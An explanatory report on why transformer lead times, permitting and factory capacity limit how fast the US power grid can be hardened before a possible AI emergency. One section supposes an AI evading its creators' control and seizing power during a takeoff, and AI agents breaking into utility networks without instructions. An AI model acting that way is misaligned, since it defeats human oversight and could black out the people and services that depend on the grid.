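# Lead times and permitting as limits on hardening the power grid before an AI emergency

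## What it means to harden a power grid, and why time matters

A power grid is the network of power plants, lines, transformers and control rooms that produces electricity and delivers it to users. Hardening a grid means physically changing it so that its equipment survives an attack or a natural hazard, or returns to service sooner afterwards. Much of this work is ordinary engineering, such as building walls, installing surge protection and storing spare equipment, but it is slow. Getting a large transformer, obtaining a construction permit or building a new factory can each take years, and a danger from a fast-improving artificial intelligence (AI) system might emerge with far less warning.

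### From the power plant to the customer

In *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal office for energy statistics, counted more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million customers on the American grid. Electricity changes voltage several times on its way through this network. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives typical figures in *Electricity Grid* (2023). Generators produce power at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV). Transformers raise it to 230 to 765 kV for long-distance transmission lines, and others lower it to 15 to 34.5 kV for local distribution. A last transformer, on a pole or in a box near the house, lowers it to the 120 or 240 volts of a household socket.

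Grids raise voltage for transmission and lower it again for delivery to reduce the energy lost as heat. A wire loses energy in proportion to the square of the current it carries, and a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Raising the voltage from 24 kV to 345 kV cuts the current to about a fourteenth and the losses in the same wire to about a two-hundredth. Without this increase, power plants could not practically supply cities hundreds of miles away.

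A transformer changes voltage using coils of wire wound around a steel core; the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages. Most large transformers are in substations, where transformers and switches change the voltage of electricity and route it. A substation also has circuit breakers, which cut the current when something goes wrong, and sensors that let the owner monitor the equipment. Some substations are right outside power plants. PJM, which operates the transmission grid in a large part of the eastern United States, explains in its *How Transmission Works Fact Sheet* that the transformers there raise the plant's output to transmission voltage. Engineers call them generator step-up transformers. If one fails and the plant has no substitute, the power it handled cannot reach the grid, even if the generator still works.

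Most of the electricity Americans use passes through a small number of transformers. The US Department of Energy (DOE) calls a transformer "large" if it can carry 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. In July 2024 the department estimated that 90 percent of the electricity Americans use passes through at least one of these transformers. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, an older Congressional Research Service report, put high-voltage transformers at less than 3 percent of the country's transformers and the share of electricity they carry at 60 to 70 percent. The 90 percent and 60 to 70 percent figures are not comparable, because the research service sorted transformers by voltage and the department by capacity.

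There are millions of small distribution transformers near homes. *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes their supply as under strain for several years, with consequences for recovery after disasters. But losing one of these transformers cuts power only to a street or a single building, while losing several large ones can black out a region.

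Grid operators must keep supply and demand balanced from moment to moment, or they risk a local or even wide-area blackout. Balancing authorities, most of them utilities, do this for their own parts of the grid. Above them, reliability coordinators watch larger areas in real time, according to *The Bulk Power System* by WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid. Both work in control centers, where they can see the state of distant substations and, in many cases, open and close breakers remotely. This makes a control center a valuable target even for an attacker who never goes near a transformer.

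The mainland United States has three large networks that run mostly independently, one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Within each, power can usually take more than one route, so a line or plant can often fail without anyone losing power. Planners size this redundancy mainly for one or two failures at a time. Hardening is largely about preparing for many more in a short time, such as ten in one night.

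No single body can order the work done. Utilities own most of the equipment, and shareholder-owned companies serve almost three-quarters of customers. State commissions approve the rates through which those companies recover costs such as that of a spare transformer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and approves mandatory reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Hardening a site may need approval from several of these parties before anyone orders a part.

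### What can go wrong

People attack substations with guns and tools. In December 2022, an attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power. Hackers can damage transformers through the computers that control the grid, or switch off a site's security systems, leaving it open to intruders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) that US intelligence agencies had warned this year of escalating cyber challenges to the energy sector. A nuclear weapon exploding above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which sends surges through electronics and power lines over a very wide area. A solar storm can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long lines into the transformers at their ends,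 an event engineers call a geomagnetic disturbance. Storms, wildfires and earthquakes break equipment directly. Transformers also wear out, though with good maintenance they last for decades.

These hazards differ in how much they damage at once. Transformers fail from age one at a time, so a utility can plan for it. A hurricane damages one region, and neighboring utilities with working equipment can send help. An electromagnetic pulse, a severe solar storm or a coordinated attack could damage many sites on the same day, and the affected utilities would all need replacements from the same few suppliers.

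### Three kinds of defense

Preventing damage means changing equipment or its surroundings beforehand, for example by building a wall that stops rifle bullets, installing a device that keeps ground currents out of a transformer, or shielding the electronics that control the breakers. Each measure protects only the site where it is installed, and mostly against the hazard it was designed for, so a wall does not protect a transformer from a solar storm.

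Keeping spares means accepting some losses and shortening the outage that follows. A spare transformer can replace one lost to any cause, at any site where its voltage, size and connections fit. However, DOE officials told GAO that each large power transformer tends to have its own design. Some utilities also keep mobile substations on flatbed trailers, but the transformers on them may differ a good deal from the large ones at fixed sites.

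Customers such as hospitals, waterworks, telephone exchanges and military bases can manage without grid power by keeping their own generators, batteries and fuel. This works whatever caused the outage, including a cyberattack that leaves every transformer intact, but only until the fuel runs out. Backup power does not strictly harden the grid, because the grid's equipment stays as vulnerable as before, though it does allow time for repairs.

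The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, similarly groups resilience measures by function, including absorbing a shock, recovering from it and adapting so that the next one does less harm. Backup power helps absorb a shock, and spare equipment speeds recovery. Most preventive work on the grid fits under adaptation, though a utility would like to do it before the shock. One of the report's examples for cyberattacks is isolating infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps critical operations going, much as a generator does for a hospital in a blackout.

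None of the three can replace the others. A country with plenty of spares but no backup power would still face weeks of outages while crews moved and connected very heavy machines. If it had backup power but no spares, the backup power would run out while factories worked through their orders.

### Lead time, completion time and the critical path

Lead time, which manufacturers quote and newspapers report, is the time from placing an order to delivery. Completion time runs from the decision to protect something until the protection works, so it also includes writing the specification, finding the money, getting permits, preparing the site, installing and testing.

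Completion time does not include the time it takes to decide to act. In August 2023 GAO recommended that DOE write two plans with time frames, one for easing the transformer shortage and the other for getting more utilities to join transformer-sharing programs. GAO still listed both recommendations as open in May 2026, 33 months later. By then DOE had convened industry groups and begun work on common transformer designs, but it had not written either plan.

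Planners work out completion times with the critical path method, which engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. Planners break a project into steps, note which steps must wait for others, and find the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* for project schedules describes this chain, the critical path, as the one that determines the earliest completion date.

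A hypothetical utility wants to keep a spare transformer ready behind a new wall at an important substation. The numbers in this example are round and don't come from a real utility.

| Step | Months | Can begin after | Earliest finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Approve the money and write the specification | 6 | the decision | 6 |
| B. Order the transformer and wait for delivery | 30 | A | 36 |
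| C. Get a construction permit | 12 | A | 18 |
| D. Build the foundation and the wall | 8 | C | 26 |
| E. Install and test | 4 | B and D | 40 |

The five durations add up to 60 months, but the project takes 40. The permit and the construction happen while the factory is building the transformer, so only the slower of the two chains counts:

6 + max(30, 12 + 8) + 4 = 40

The critical path is A, B, E. The lead time is 30 months and the completion time 40.

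The permit and the construction could start up to ten months late without delaying the project, an allowance schedulers call float. Because the permit is off the critical path, a law that halved the time it takes would not finish the project any sooner. Cutting the factory's time from 30 months to 18 would shorten the project by only ten months, because the permit and the construction would then be the slower chain, and the project would take 30 months.

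Schedulers also run the calculation backward, starting from the date they need the result and subtracting the time each step takes to find the latest date it can begin. GAO's *The Forward and Backward Pass* works through this procedure using the building of a house. The latest start date for a whole defense is the date of need minus the completion time. If the utility needed its spare by the beginning of January 2030, it had to decide by the beginning of September 2026, but it could put off the permit application until January 2028.

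eCampusOntario's *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* explains that the method assumes steps of fixed duration and largely ignores limits on labor and equipment. This weakness matters a great deal for a national program. Suppose the utility wants ten of these spares and the factory can deliver one every six months. The chart shows the ten projects running side by side and finishing in 40 months, but the tenth transformer arrives 54 months after the first, so the last site is ready in month 94. Projects that the chart shows in parallel must wait their turn when they need the same factory, crane or crew. Real durations also vary, so GAO advises planners to simulate the schedule many times and state how confident they are in a date.

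### What counts as an AI emergency

Writers on AI policy use "emergency" for very different events. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses it only for catastrophes at least on the scale of a major natural disaster, including one in which an AI evades its creators' control, acquires resources and amasses power. Three situations matter for the grid.

One possible AI emergency is a takeover attempt by a rapidly improving system. Some researchers expect a takeoff, a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and fear that a system might try to seize power during or after that period. Whether such a system would attack the grid is debatable. Blackouts would hamper the people resisting it, but the system would run in data centers that need electricity, which would give it a reason to leave at least part of the grid alone until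 it has its own supply.

People could also use AI to mount attacks that they could not otherwise have planned or carried out. Their motives would be familiar, but an attack would require less skill and fewer people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism "may be particularly crucial in the coming months".

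The remaining case does not require anyone to intend harm. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with computer tools, may act outside their instructions, for example by breaking into a network without being asked to. If that network belongs to a utility, its operators face a cyberattack whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

Human attackers can shoot at a substation themselves, but an AI agent has to work through computers or people. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) requires a nuclear weapon and a rocket, so it is relevant mainly if an AI crisis sets states against each other. Solar storms and hurricanes are unrelated to AI, but the transformers they destroy have to be replaced by the same factories that would replace those lost in an attack.

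Warning time is the time between recognizing a danger and needing the defense against it. If the hypothetical utility started its 40-month project on receiving twelve months' warning, it would finish 28 months too late. To finish in time, it would have had to commit to the project at least 28 months before the warning came. Nobody knows how much warning there would be before an AI emergency, and forecasts of AI progress differ by decades.

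*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) compares AI emergencies to terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, urgent threats that governments prepare for without knowing their likelihood or exact form. An obvious objection to hardening the grid early is that customers would pay now for protection against something that may never happen. The strength of this objection depends on the measure. A spare transformer is useful whenever an old one fails, but shielding against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse has much less everyday use, so the case for starting on it early rests almost entirely on that rare event.

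## How a large transformer is ordered, built and delivered

In the hypothetical utility's schedule, the wait for the transformer took up 30 of the project's 40 months. For much of a wait like that, the factory is working on other customers' earlier orders instead of the transformer. How much an emergency could shorten the wait depends on how much of it is spent in this queue rather than in production.

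### Specification, bidding and design

A utility starts by writing a specification, which gives the voltages on both sides, the power the transformer must carry, the energy losses the utility will accept, the noise limit and the space available on the site. It also gives the impedance, the transformer's opposition to the flow of current. Impedance determines how much current flows during a short circuit and how two transformers side by side share their load, so a unit with the wrong impedance may be useless at a site even if its voltages fit.

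The utility then asks manufacturers for bids, usually only those it has already vetted. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) lists the vetting and the bidding among the reasons buying a large transformer takes so long. Engineers compare the bids on price and on the energy each design would waste over several decades.

Published lead times leave all of this out. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a summary of the consulting firm's equipment surveys, gives its figures in weeks after receipt of order ("ARO").

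After receiving an order, the manufacturer's engineers size the core and design the windings, the insulation, the cooling and the bracing that holds the windings still during a short circuit. Once the utility has reviewed the drawings, the factory orders steel, copper and bought-in parts such as bushings, the insulated terminals through which high-voltage conductors leave the tank.

Engineers repeat most of this work for nearly every unit. In *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a presentation to the grid operator PJM, Pereira (2026) estimated that manufacturers build about 1.3 large transformers per design, so a factory making 30 units a year needs about 23 designs. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (NIAC, 2024) says custom specifications make mass production impractical and slow automation. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of executives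 and state and local officials, wrote the report for the US president. One large manufacturer told the council that more standard designs could raise output at its existing plants by a significant factor.

### In the factory

The core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes most easily in one direction. Workers cut the sheets and stack them so that the magnetic field runs in that direction all the way around. An insulating coating separates the sheets because, in a solid block of steel, the changing field would drive large currents that waste energy and overheat the core.

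The windings are coils of copper conductor wrapped in paper. Skilled winders build them on large rotating frames, mostly by hand, and a flaw inside a coil can cause a failure years later. Copper and electrical steel account for more than half the cost of the transformer, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Wood Mackenzie lists winding wire as a bottleneck too, because the supply of wire that meets the required specifications is limited. Cranes lower the finished coils over the upright legs of the core, and workers close the top of the core and connect the leads.

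Then the assembly has to dry. Its paper and pressboard insulation absorbs moisture from the air, and the moisture weakens it and speeds its aging. The manufacturer heats the core and coils in a vacuum chamber, usually for days, until almost all the water has gone. More workers would hardly speed this up, because the water has to move out through thick insulation and too much heat damages the paper.

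Crews tighten the coils, which shrink as they dry, and lower the whole assembly into a welded steel tank. They fill the tank with oil under vacuum so that no air pockets remain. The oil insulates the coils and carries their heat to radiators on the outside.

In the test hall, engineers check the voltage ratio, losses and impedance against the contract. They run the transformer hot, then apply voltages far above normal, including short pulses that imitate lightning. If a unit fails, workers have to open it and may have to rewind a coil, which can add months to the order. The repair also takes up space that the next order needs.

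Manufacturers seldom publish times for the separate steps, so a better guide to the total is the lead time in a year when factories had fewer orders. The U.S. Department of Energy put the usual wait for 2010, soon after the financial crisis, at 5 to 16 months from order to delivery. It warned that the wait could exceed 20 months if a manufacturer had trouble getting key parts or materials.

### Moving several hundred tons

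Large transformers weigh roughly 100 to 400 tons. Before shipping one, the factory drains the oil, removes the bushings, radiators and other projecting parts, and fills the tank with dry gas to keep moisture out. The load can still exceed 150 tons. Transformers bound for the United States often travel by sea because American factories supply only about 20 percent of the large power transformers the country needs, according to a NIAC estimate.

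Railroads carry many transformers inland. An ordinary freight car can carry about 100 tons, so heavier transformers need special cars with many axles. The largest type, the Schnabel car, separates in the middle and grips the transformer between its two halves, so the load becomes part of the car. Few of these cars exist, and shippers have to book them in advance. Before accepting the load, each railroad checks that it will fit through the tunnels and under the bridges on the route, and that the track and bridges can bear the weight.

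A large transformer often travels the last miles by road. Pereira points out that many large transformers are in isolated areas, which may have no rail spur. A truck on American interstate highways can weigh up to 40 tons without a special permit, and a 200-ton transformer weighs five times that, not counting the trailer. The hauler needs a permit from every state on the route and often from counties and cities. Officials may ask engineers to check each bridge, and the hauler may have to reinforce a weak bridge or find a way around it. Police close lanes, and utility crews lift overhead wires out of the way.

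Before it needs to move a transformer, a utility can survey the route to each critical substation, identify the weak bridges and agree on the route with the state. But it usually can't hold a permit indefinitely, because states issue permits for a particular load and a limited period. Governors often relax trucking rules for relief supplies after a disaster, and they might do the same for transformers, but engineers would still have to confirm that the bridges could take the load. After a coordinated attack, utilities would also need the same few rail cars and heavy haulers to move several transformers to different places at once.

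At the substation, crews jack the transformer off the trailer and slide it onto its foundation. They refit the parts, draw a vacuum in the tank, pump in the oil and let it settle. Engineers repeat some of the factory tests to check whether anything inside shifted during the journey. They then energize the transformer with no load, monitor it for a time and connect it to the grid. The hypothetical schedule allowed four months for installation and testing.

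### Waiting for a turn

Suppose a factory has 125 orders ahead of a new one and finishes 50 units a year. Its workers need 125 ÷ 50 = 2.5 years to clear the backlog before they start on the new order. If design, construction, testing and delivery then take another year, the transformer arrives three and a half years after the order. In general:

lead time = orders ahead ÷ units finished per year + time to build and deliver

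In this example, cutting the time to build from twelve months to six brings delivery forward by six months. Doubling the factory's output brings it forward by 15 months, because the backlog then clears in 15 months instead of 30. If the factory receives 60 orders a year and finishes 50, the backlog grows by 10 units a year, so a customer who waits a year to order receives the transformer about a year and ten weeks later.

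In mid-2025 the average lead time for a power transformer was 128 weeks, or about 29 months. If building and delivering one still took 5 to 16 months, as in 2010, the order spent roughly the other 13 to 24 months in the queue. The time in the queue may have been shorter, because shortages of material and labor also slow the work itself.

A government that moved its order to the front of the queue could save only the waiting time. The transformer would still take 5 to 16 months, which is too long if the warning came only a few weeks ahead. If 40 emergency orders reached the factory in the example at once, it would start the last one almost ten months after the first, and every ordinary order would be delayed by about ten months. Most of the factories that supply the United States are abroad, where governments might want their own orders filled first.

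Customers who plan ahead reserve places in the queue. Manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities have been committing to purchases five to ten years ahead and have already reserved significant capacity. American utilities have mostly bought without long-term contracts, partly because they know their specific projects only a few years in advance, and state regulators may question money tied up in equipment. *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, a Wood Mackenzie analysis by Schwartz, describes buyers who commit years ahead to a voltage and a capacity, then settle the details with the manufacturer 16 weeks before production starts. A utility could reserve capacity for spares the same way, before it knows exactly which units it will want. For a large transformer, it would probably have to choose a design the factory had built before, since 16 weeks leaves little time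 to engineer a new one.

Many projects in the queue will never be built. When a developer cancels, the reserved production slot still has value because the factory can offer it to another customer. That customer would rarely want the transformer itself, because it was designed for another site.

### Lead times from 2010 to 2026

Lead times roughly tripled in the early 2020s. Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, also from Wood Mackenzie, puts the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. Schwartz gave a 2024 average of about 150 weeks for power and step-up transformers alone. EEPower's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (2025) reports that lead times for both types have stayed above 100 weeks since 2023.

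Waits shortened a little between the first and second quarters of 2025. The average in Wood Mackenzie's survey fell from 138 weeks to 128 for power transformers and from 148 to 143 for generator step-up units. Some sources, including Power Magazine, give 144 instead of 143, apparently because of rounding.

Evidence for 2026 is thinner. Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* states that lead times for step-up units passed 160 weeks early in the year, but this newsletter for householders gives the figure second-hand, so it deserves less weight than a survey. In May, pv magazine USA (2026) cited analysts at the accounting and consulting firm PwC who put waits for high-capacity units at up to four years. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* draws on a July 2026 review by CoBank, a bank that lends to rural utilities,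 which found that some grid equipment once available in under a year had taken three or four years. For transformers, however, the article relies on the mid-2025 survey.

| Date | Lead time | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5 to 16 months | Usual range for large power transformers | U.S. Department of Energy |
| 2021 | About 12 months | Average | Chopra and Boucher |
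| 2024 | About 28 months | Average | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | 18 to 48 months | Range for large units | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | About 35 months | Average for power and step-up units | Schwartz |
| 2024 | 24 to 48 months, and 60 at one US factory | Manufacturers' own accounts | NIAC |
| July 2024 | 36 months common, 60 the maximum | Large power transformers | Energy department's report to Congress |
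| Mid-2025 | About 29 months for power transformers, 33 for step-up units | Survey averages | Wood Mackenzie |
| Early 2026 | Over 36 months | Step-up units, second-hand report | Energy News Beat |
| May 2026 | Up to 48 months | Longest waits for high-capacity units | pv magazine USA |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the sizes counted. The Energy Department defines a large transformer as one rated at 100 MVA or more, whereas NIAC counts everything that operates above 34.5 kV, which includes much smaller machines. Wood Mackenzie groups lead times by type, not voltage, so its step-up category includes both the small transformer at a solar farm and the enormous one at a nuclear plant. When the firm modeled the effect of tariffs on a step-up transformer, it used a 20 MVA unit, a fifth of the department's threshold. Its averages therefore probably understate the wait for the units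 whose loss would do the most damage.

Some lead-time figures are averages and others are extremes. NIAC found both 120 weeks and 210 weeks in the same Wood Mackenzie analysis and presumed that 210 was the top of the range. The council's own figure of two to four years came from executives of two manufacturers, Hitachi Energy and Xignux, at a meeting in April 2024. Manufacturers know their own order books best, but they had an interest in describing a severe shortage, since the council went on to recommend tax credits and grants for domestic production.

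Surveys and quotations can also differ widely. One article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites both a Wood Mackenzie range of 80 to 120 weeks for larger transformers and a statement by Hitachi Energy's Wolken that transmission-scale units take three to six years, with specialized ones taking longest. Wood Mackenzie's range describes the market as a whole, while Wolken's is what one busy manufacturer tells its customers. A customer with a long-standing contract may wait far less than a new one. Schwartz observed that suppliers were still choosing whom to work with and preferred large, repeated orders to small, complex ones, which would put a utility that wanted one unusual spare at a disadvantage.

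Most of this evidence fits an average wait of two and a half to three years, and about four years for the largest or most unusual units. Four years is the safer figure for planning, because the transformers most worth replacing are among the largest. With a lead time of 48 months instead of 30, the hypothetical project takes 6 + 48 + 4 = 58 months. To have its spare ready by January 2030, the utility would have had to decide by March 2025.

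### Who else is in the queue

Utilities buying spares compete with all other transformer buyers. Demand from new power plants is growing fastest, because each plant needs at least one step-up transformer. Wood Mackenzie estimates that between 2019 and 2025 American demand rose by 274 percent for step-up transformers and by 116 percent for other power transformers. It attributes the larger increase to renewable energy.

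Solar power needs more transformer capacity for the same energy because panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud. NIAC compares a 1,000-megawatt (MW) conventional plant running at 90 percent of its capacity over a year with solar farms averaging 18 percent:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 = 7.9 million megawatt-hours

5,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.18 = 7.9 million megawatt-hours

The solar farms need five times as much transformer capacity to deliver the same energy. Their transformers are usually smaller than those of a big conventional plant, but there are more of them, and they occupy the same engineers and often the same workshops.

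Data center operators also compete with power developers for limited production slots, according to pv magazine USA. In early 2025, Wood Mackenzie put planned data centers in the United States at more than 125 gigawatts. In its breakdown, they directly increase demand for smaller distribution transformers, switchgear, breakers and wire. They add to demand for large transformers mostly by increasing electricity use, which obliges utilities to build more substations and power plants. Data centers built to develop AI are therefore lengthening the wait for some of the equipment that would protect the grid in an AI emergency.

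Demand to replace old units is harder to measure. The U.S. Department of Energy put the average age of installed large transformers at 38 to 40 years, and Chopra and Boucher describe a replacement program lasting decades as units outlive a design life of 35 to 40. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traces the department's figure to estimates that industry participants gave at a 2011 hearing in a trade dispute over Korean imports, not to a register of individual transformers. Nobody can infer from that figure how many replacements are due in a given year. Utilities can postpone a planned replacement if the old unit is still sound, so they could defer part of this demand in an emergency.

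Hardening the grid adds orders, and Wood Mackenzie lists it among the causes of the shortage. It also lists storms, which damage equipment that utilities then have to replace. The number of weather disasters costing at least a billion dollars rose from 8 in 2014 to 27 in 2024.

The firm forecasts that the annual shortfall of step-up transformers will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to about 140 in 2030, as support for renewable energy declines and new factories open. But a utility that waits two years to order a spare will receive it later than if it had ordered now, unless the lead time falls by at least two years in the meantime, from 36 months to 12, for example. None of the forecasts implies a drop that fast, and Schwartz thought in 2024 that a return to normal was more than five years away.

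### Circuit breakers and switchgear

A new transformer is of little use without working breakers. Many breakers come as part of switchgear, an assembly of breakers, switches and protective devices. Gunfire or an explosion can destroy this equipment along with the transformer, and a repair crew needs all of it.

Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for switchgear at 47 weeks in the first quarter of 2025 and 44 in the second, about a third of the wait for a power transformer. Elsewhere in the same summary, the firm defines high-voltage switchgear as 16 to 75 kV, so the average is of little use for estimating the wait for equipment at a substation of 345 kV or above.

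Public figures on lead times for high-voltage circuit breakers are even scarcer. Wood Mackenzie tracks these lead times for subscribers, but its public summary covers only demand and prices. Demand for the breakers grew by 68 percent between 2019 and 2025, and their prices rose by 47 percent between January 2021 and March 2025. National Law Review lists breakers and switchgear among the items now delaying utility projects but gives no lead time for either. NIAC called for more domestic or diversified production of both.

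In the hypothetical schedule, a utility that ordered switchgear in month 6 would have it by month 16 or 17, well before the transformer arrives in month 36. If a high-voltage breaker ordered in the same month took 36 months, it would arrive in month 42. The breaker would then replace the transformer on the critical path, and the project would take 46 months instead of 40. Even a utility with a spare transformer in storage needs a quoted lead time for each item to tell which one will hold up the project.

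## Why transformer output rises slowly

Doubling a factory's output would halve the time it needs to fill its existing orders, but no manufacturer can double output in a few months. Recent plans for new American transformer factories allow roughly two to four years between announcement and first unit. Before a factory can open, its owner needs machines, steel, parts and trained workers, and has to expect that customers will still be ordering when it opens.

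### Machines, parts and workers

Transformer factories need specialized machines to cut core steel to fine tolerances and to turn the coils while workers wind them, along with vacuum chambers big enough to hold a whole core and its coils. Bruno Melles, who runs Hitachi Energy's transformer business, said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* that the wait for factory equipment is two to four years, especially for the advanced systems used to make large power transformers.

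The wait for machines therefore sets, or nearly sets, how soon any new factory can open. Hitachi Energy's next plant in Virginia will take about three years to build. A second construction crew could bring the opening forward if the machines arrived after two years, but not if they took four. A manufacturer can gain time by ordering machines before it has a building to put them in, but this ties up money in a factory it may never finish.

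Expanding an existing plant costs much less than building a new one. According to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million in Georgia to raise output by 70 percent, and HD Hyundai Electric was enlarging its Alabama operation to raise its US production by 30 percent by 2026. Lutz (2026) reported another expansion in November 2026, in *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity*. A company expanding a plant already owns the cranes and the test hall, but any new machines take as long to arrive as they would for a new factory.

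A shortage of parts can also hold up a factory that has everything else. Bushings were enough of a bottleneck in August 2026 that a local television station covered the opening of one manufacturer's first American factory (WSOC TV, *Manufacturer opens first US factory in Charlotte*, 2026). A transformer can't go through its high-voltage tests or ship to a substation without its bushings. Hitachi Energy is building a $106 million parts factory in Tennessee, which it expects to open in mid-2027, a year or more before its new transformer plant.

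Engineers and winders take years to train. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, told pv magazine that training new engineers slows expansion because manufacturers often have to design transformers for individual projects. Hitachi Energy, which employs about 850 people at its Virginia site, will need about 825 more there. Virginia Transformer plans to hire 1,100 people for a plant in Alabama that will make units of up to 500 MVA. Plant Services' *Virginia Transformer to build new Alabama transformer plant, hire 1,100* describes an on-site training center and a layout based on the company's factory in Georgia. In an emergency, a government could pay for night shifts, but the people best able to work them would already have jobs at other transformer factories.

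### One American source of core steel

Only a few steelmakers produce grain-oriented electrical steel, because making it requires rolling and heating the steel so that nearly all its crystals line up. *Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs* (Garrett, 2026), an article reposted on an investment blog, identifies Cleveland-Cliffs as the only US producer. That is not a strong source, but *The Four Critical Chokeholds on the Transformer Supply Chain*, from Qualitrol, which sells monitoring equipment to utilities, also describes reliance on a single supplier of core steel as a problem.

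A new transformer factory does not increase the supply of electrical steel. If several open in the same few years, they will have to compete for Cleveland-Cliffs's output or import steel, which tariffs have made more expensive. According to POWER, wider duties on steel and aluminum raise costs for American transformer makers that buy foreign electrical steel or finished cores. The same round of trade measures put tariffs of up to 50 percent on copper, the other main material. Tariffs on materials therefore raise the operating costs of the same factories that tariffs on finished transformers encourage companies to build in the United States.

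Relying on one company also creates a risk in emergencies, because a fire or cyberattack that stopped its production would leave every American factory dependent on imported steel, possibly when many utilities needed replacement transformers. Manufacturers could reduce this risk cheaply by keeping more steel in stock. They could buy it before knowing what their customers will order, because core steel suits many designs, while a finished transformer fits few sites.

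### Imports

The United States imports most of its large power transformers, so American buyers benefit when foreign factories expand, but they share the extra output with the rest of the world. Hitachi Energy is spending 270 million Canadian dollars to nearly triple its output of large transformers in Varennes, Quebec, and in August 2026 it announced a $300 million expansion in Hefei, China.

American buyers may not be able to use all of the foreign output. On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which lets the Department of Energy block or set conditions on purchases of foreign grid equipment that it links to certain foreign entities and considers a security risk. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) explains that the order does not ban foreign equipment outright and that the department has not yet decided which equipment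 it will cover. The department asked for public comment until October 9. A rule aimed at a few Chinese companies would probably have little effect on the supply of large transformers, but a broad one could lengthen the wait for years, since the American factories that might replace the imports are still under construction.

There is a real security argument for the order. A transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, but many come with electronic monitors and controls that their makers can reach remotely, and an attacker might use those connections. A utility can often remove or replace the electronics and keep the transformer, so rules covering only the electronics would cause much less delay than rules covering the whole machine.

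### Fear of the next slump

Manufacturers are cautious because of what followed earlier booms. Fortune (2024) attributed the shortage to years of underinvestment and industry consolidation. Gonzalez Isla describes a decade of roughly flat demand in which companies ran their factories below capacity and closed some, and she says many now suspect that the current surge will also be short.

Manufacturers' caution makes sense because factories take a long time to build. In Transformer Technology's *Siemens Energy to Begin U.S. Production of Large Power Transformers by 2027*, Siemens Energy board member Tim Holt said booms in grid expansion usually last two to three years. A company that started a three-year factory project when orders surged would open the factory just as an ordinary boom ended. Holt expected this boom to last longer, and Siemens Energy is building. But nobody can know in advance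 how long a boom will last, and a factory has to earn back its cost over decades.

Forecasts for 2030 give manufacturers some reason to be cautious about adding capacity. EEPower reported that Wood Mackenzie expects most kinds of transformer to still be in slight shortage that year. It also expects a surplus of small pole-mounted transformers, which would leave their makers with idle machines and falling prices. Makers of large units could face a surplus a few years later.

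Long contracts move some of this risk to the customer. BloombergNEF's Gonzalez Isla describes framework agreements in which a large buyer commits to a target volume over several years instead of ordering project by project. Melles confirmed that Hitachi Energy uses these agreements, along with contracts that reserve capacity, and said they help the company decide when to expand. Utilities that want spares in the 2030s could encourage new factories by committing to buy now, although their regulators would have to accept spending on transformers years before anyone needed them.

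### Three factories, from announcement to first unit

In February 2024, Siemens Energy announced its first American factory for large power transformers, an expansion of its site in Charlotte, North Carolina. The company planned to begin construction that year and make the first units in early 2026. By June 2025 it had moved the start of production to 2027 (Steitz 2025, *Siemens Energy Targets US Transformer Production in 2027, Can Further Expand Factory*, Reuters). The project had grown from about two years to about three, even though the company has made transformers for more than a century and has operated in the state since 1969.

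Siemens Energy plans to make 24 large transformers a year at its Charlotte factory at first and 57 at full capacity, according to Manufacturing Dive. If an attack destroyed 50 transformers of a kind the factory could make, replacing them would take about two years at the first rate and a little under eleven months at the second, even if the factory made nothing else. In February 2026, before the factory had made anything, Siemens Energy announced that it would expand the site. City of Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* (2026) describes the expansion as part of a $421 million program across North Carolina that also covers gas turbines and generators.

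Hitachi Energy's plant in South Boston, Virginia, will cost $457 million and, according to the company, will be the country's largest for large power transformers. Its parent company, Hitachi (2025), announced the plant in September 2025. A spokesman then told Manufacturing Dive that construction would begin before the end of the year and that the plant should be operating by 2028, with full production somewhat later. Behr (2025) reported in *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory* that the plant would open in the second half of 2028.

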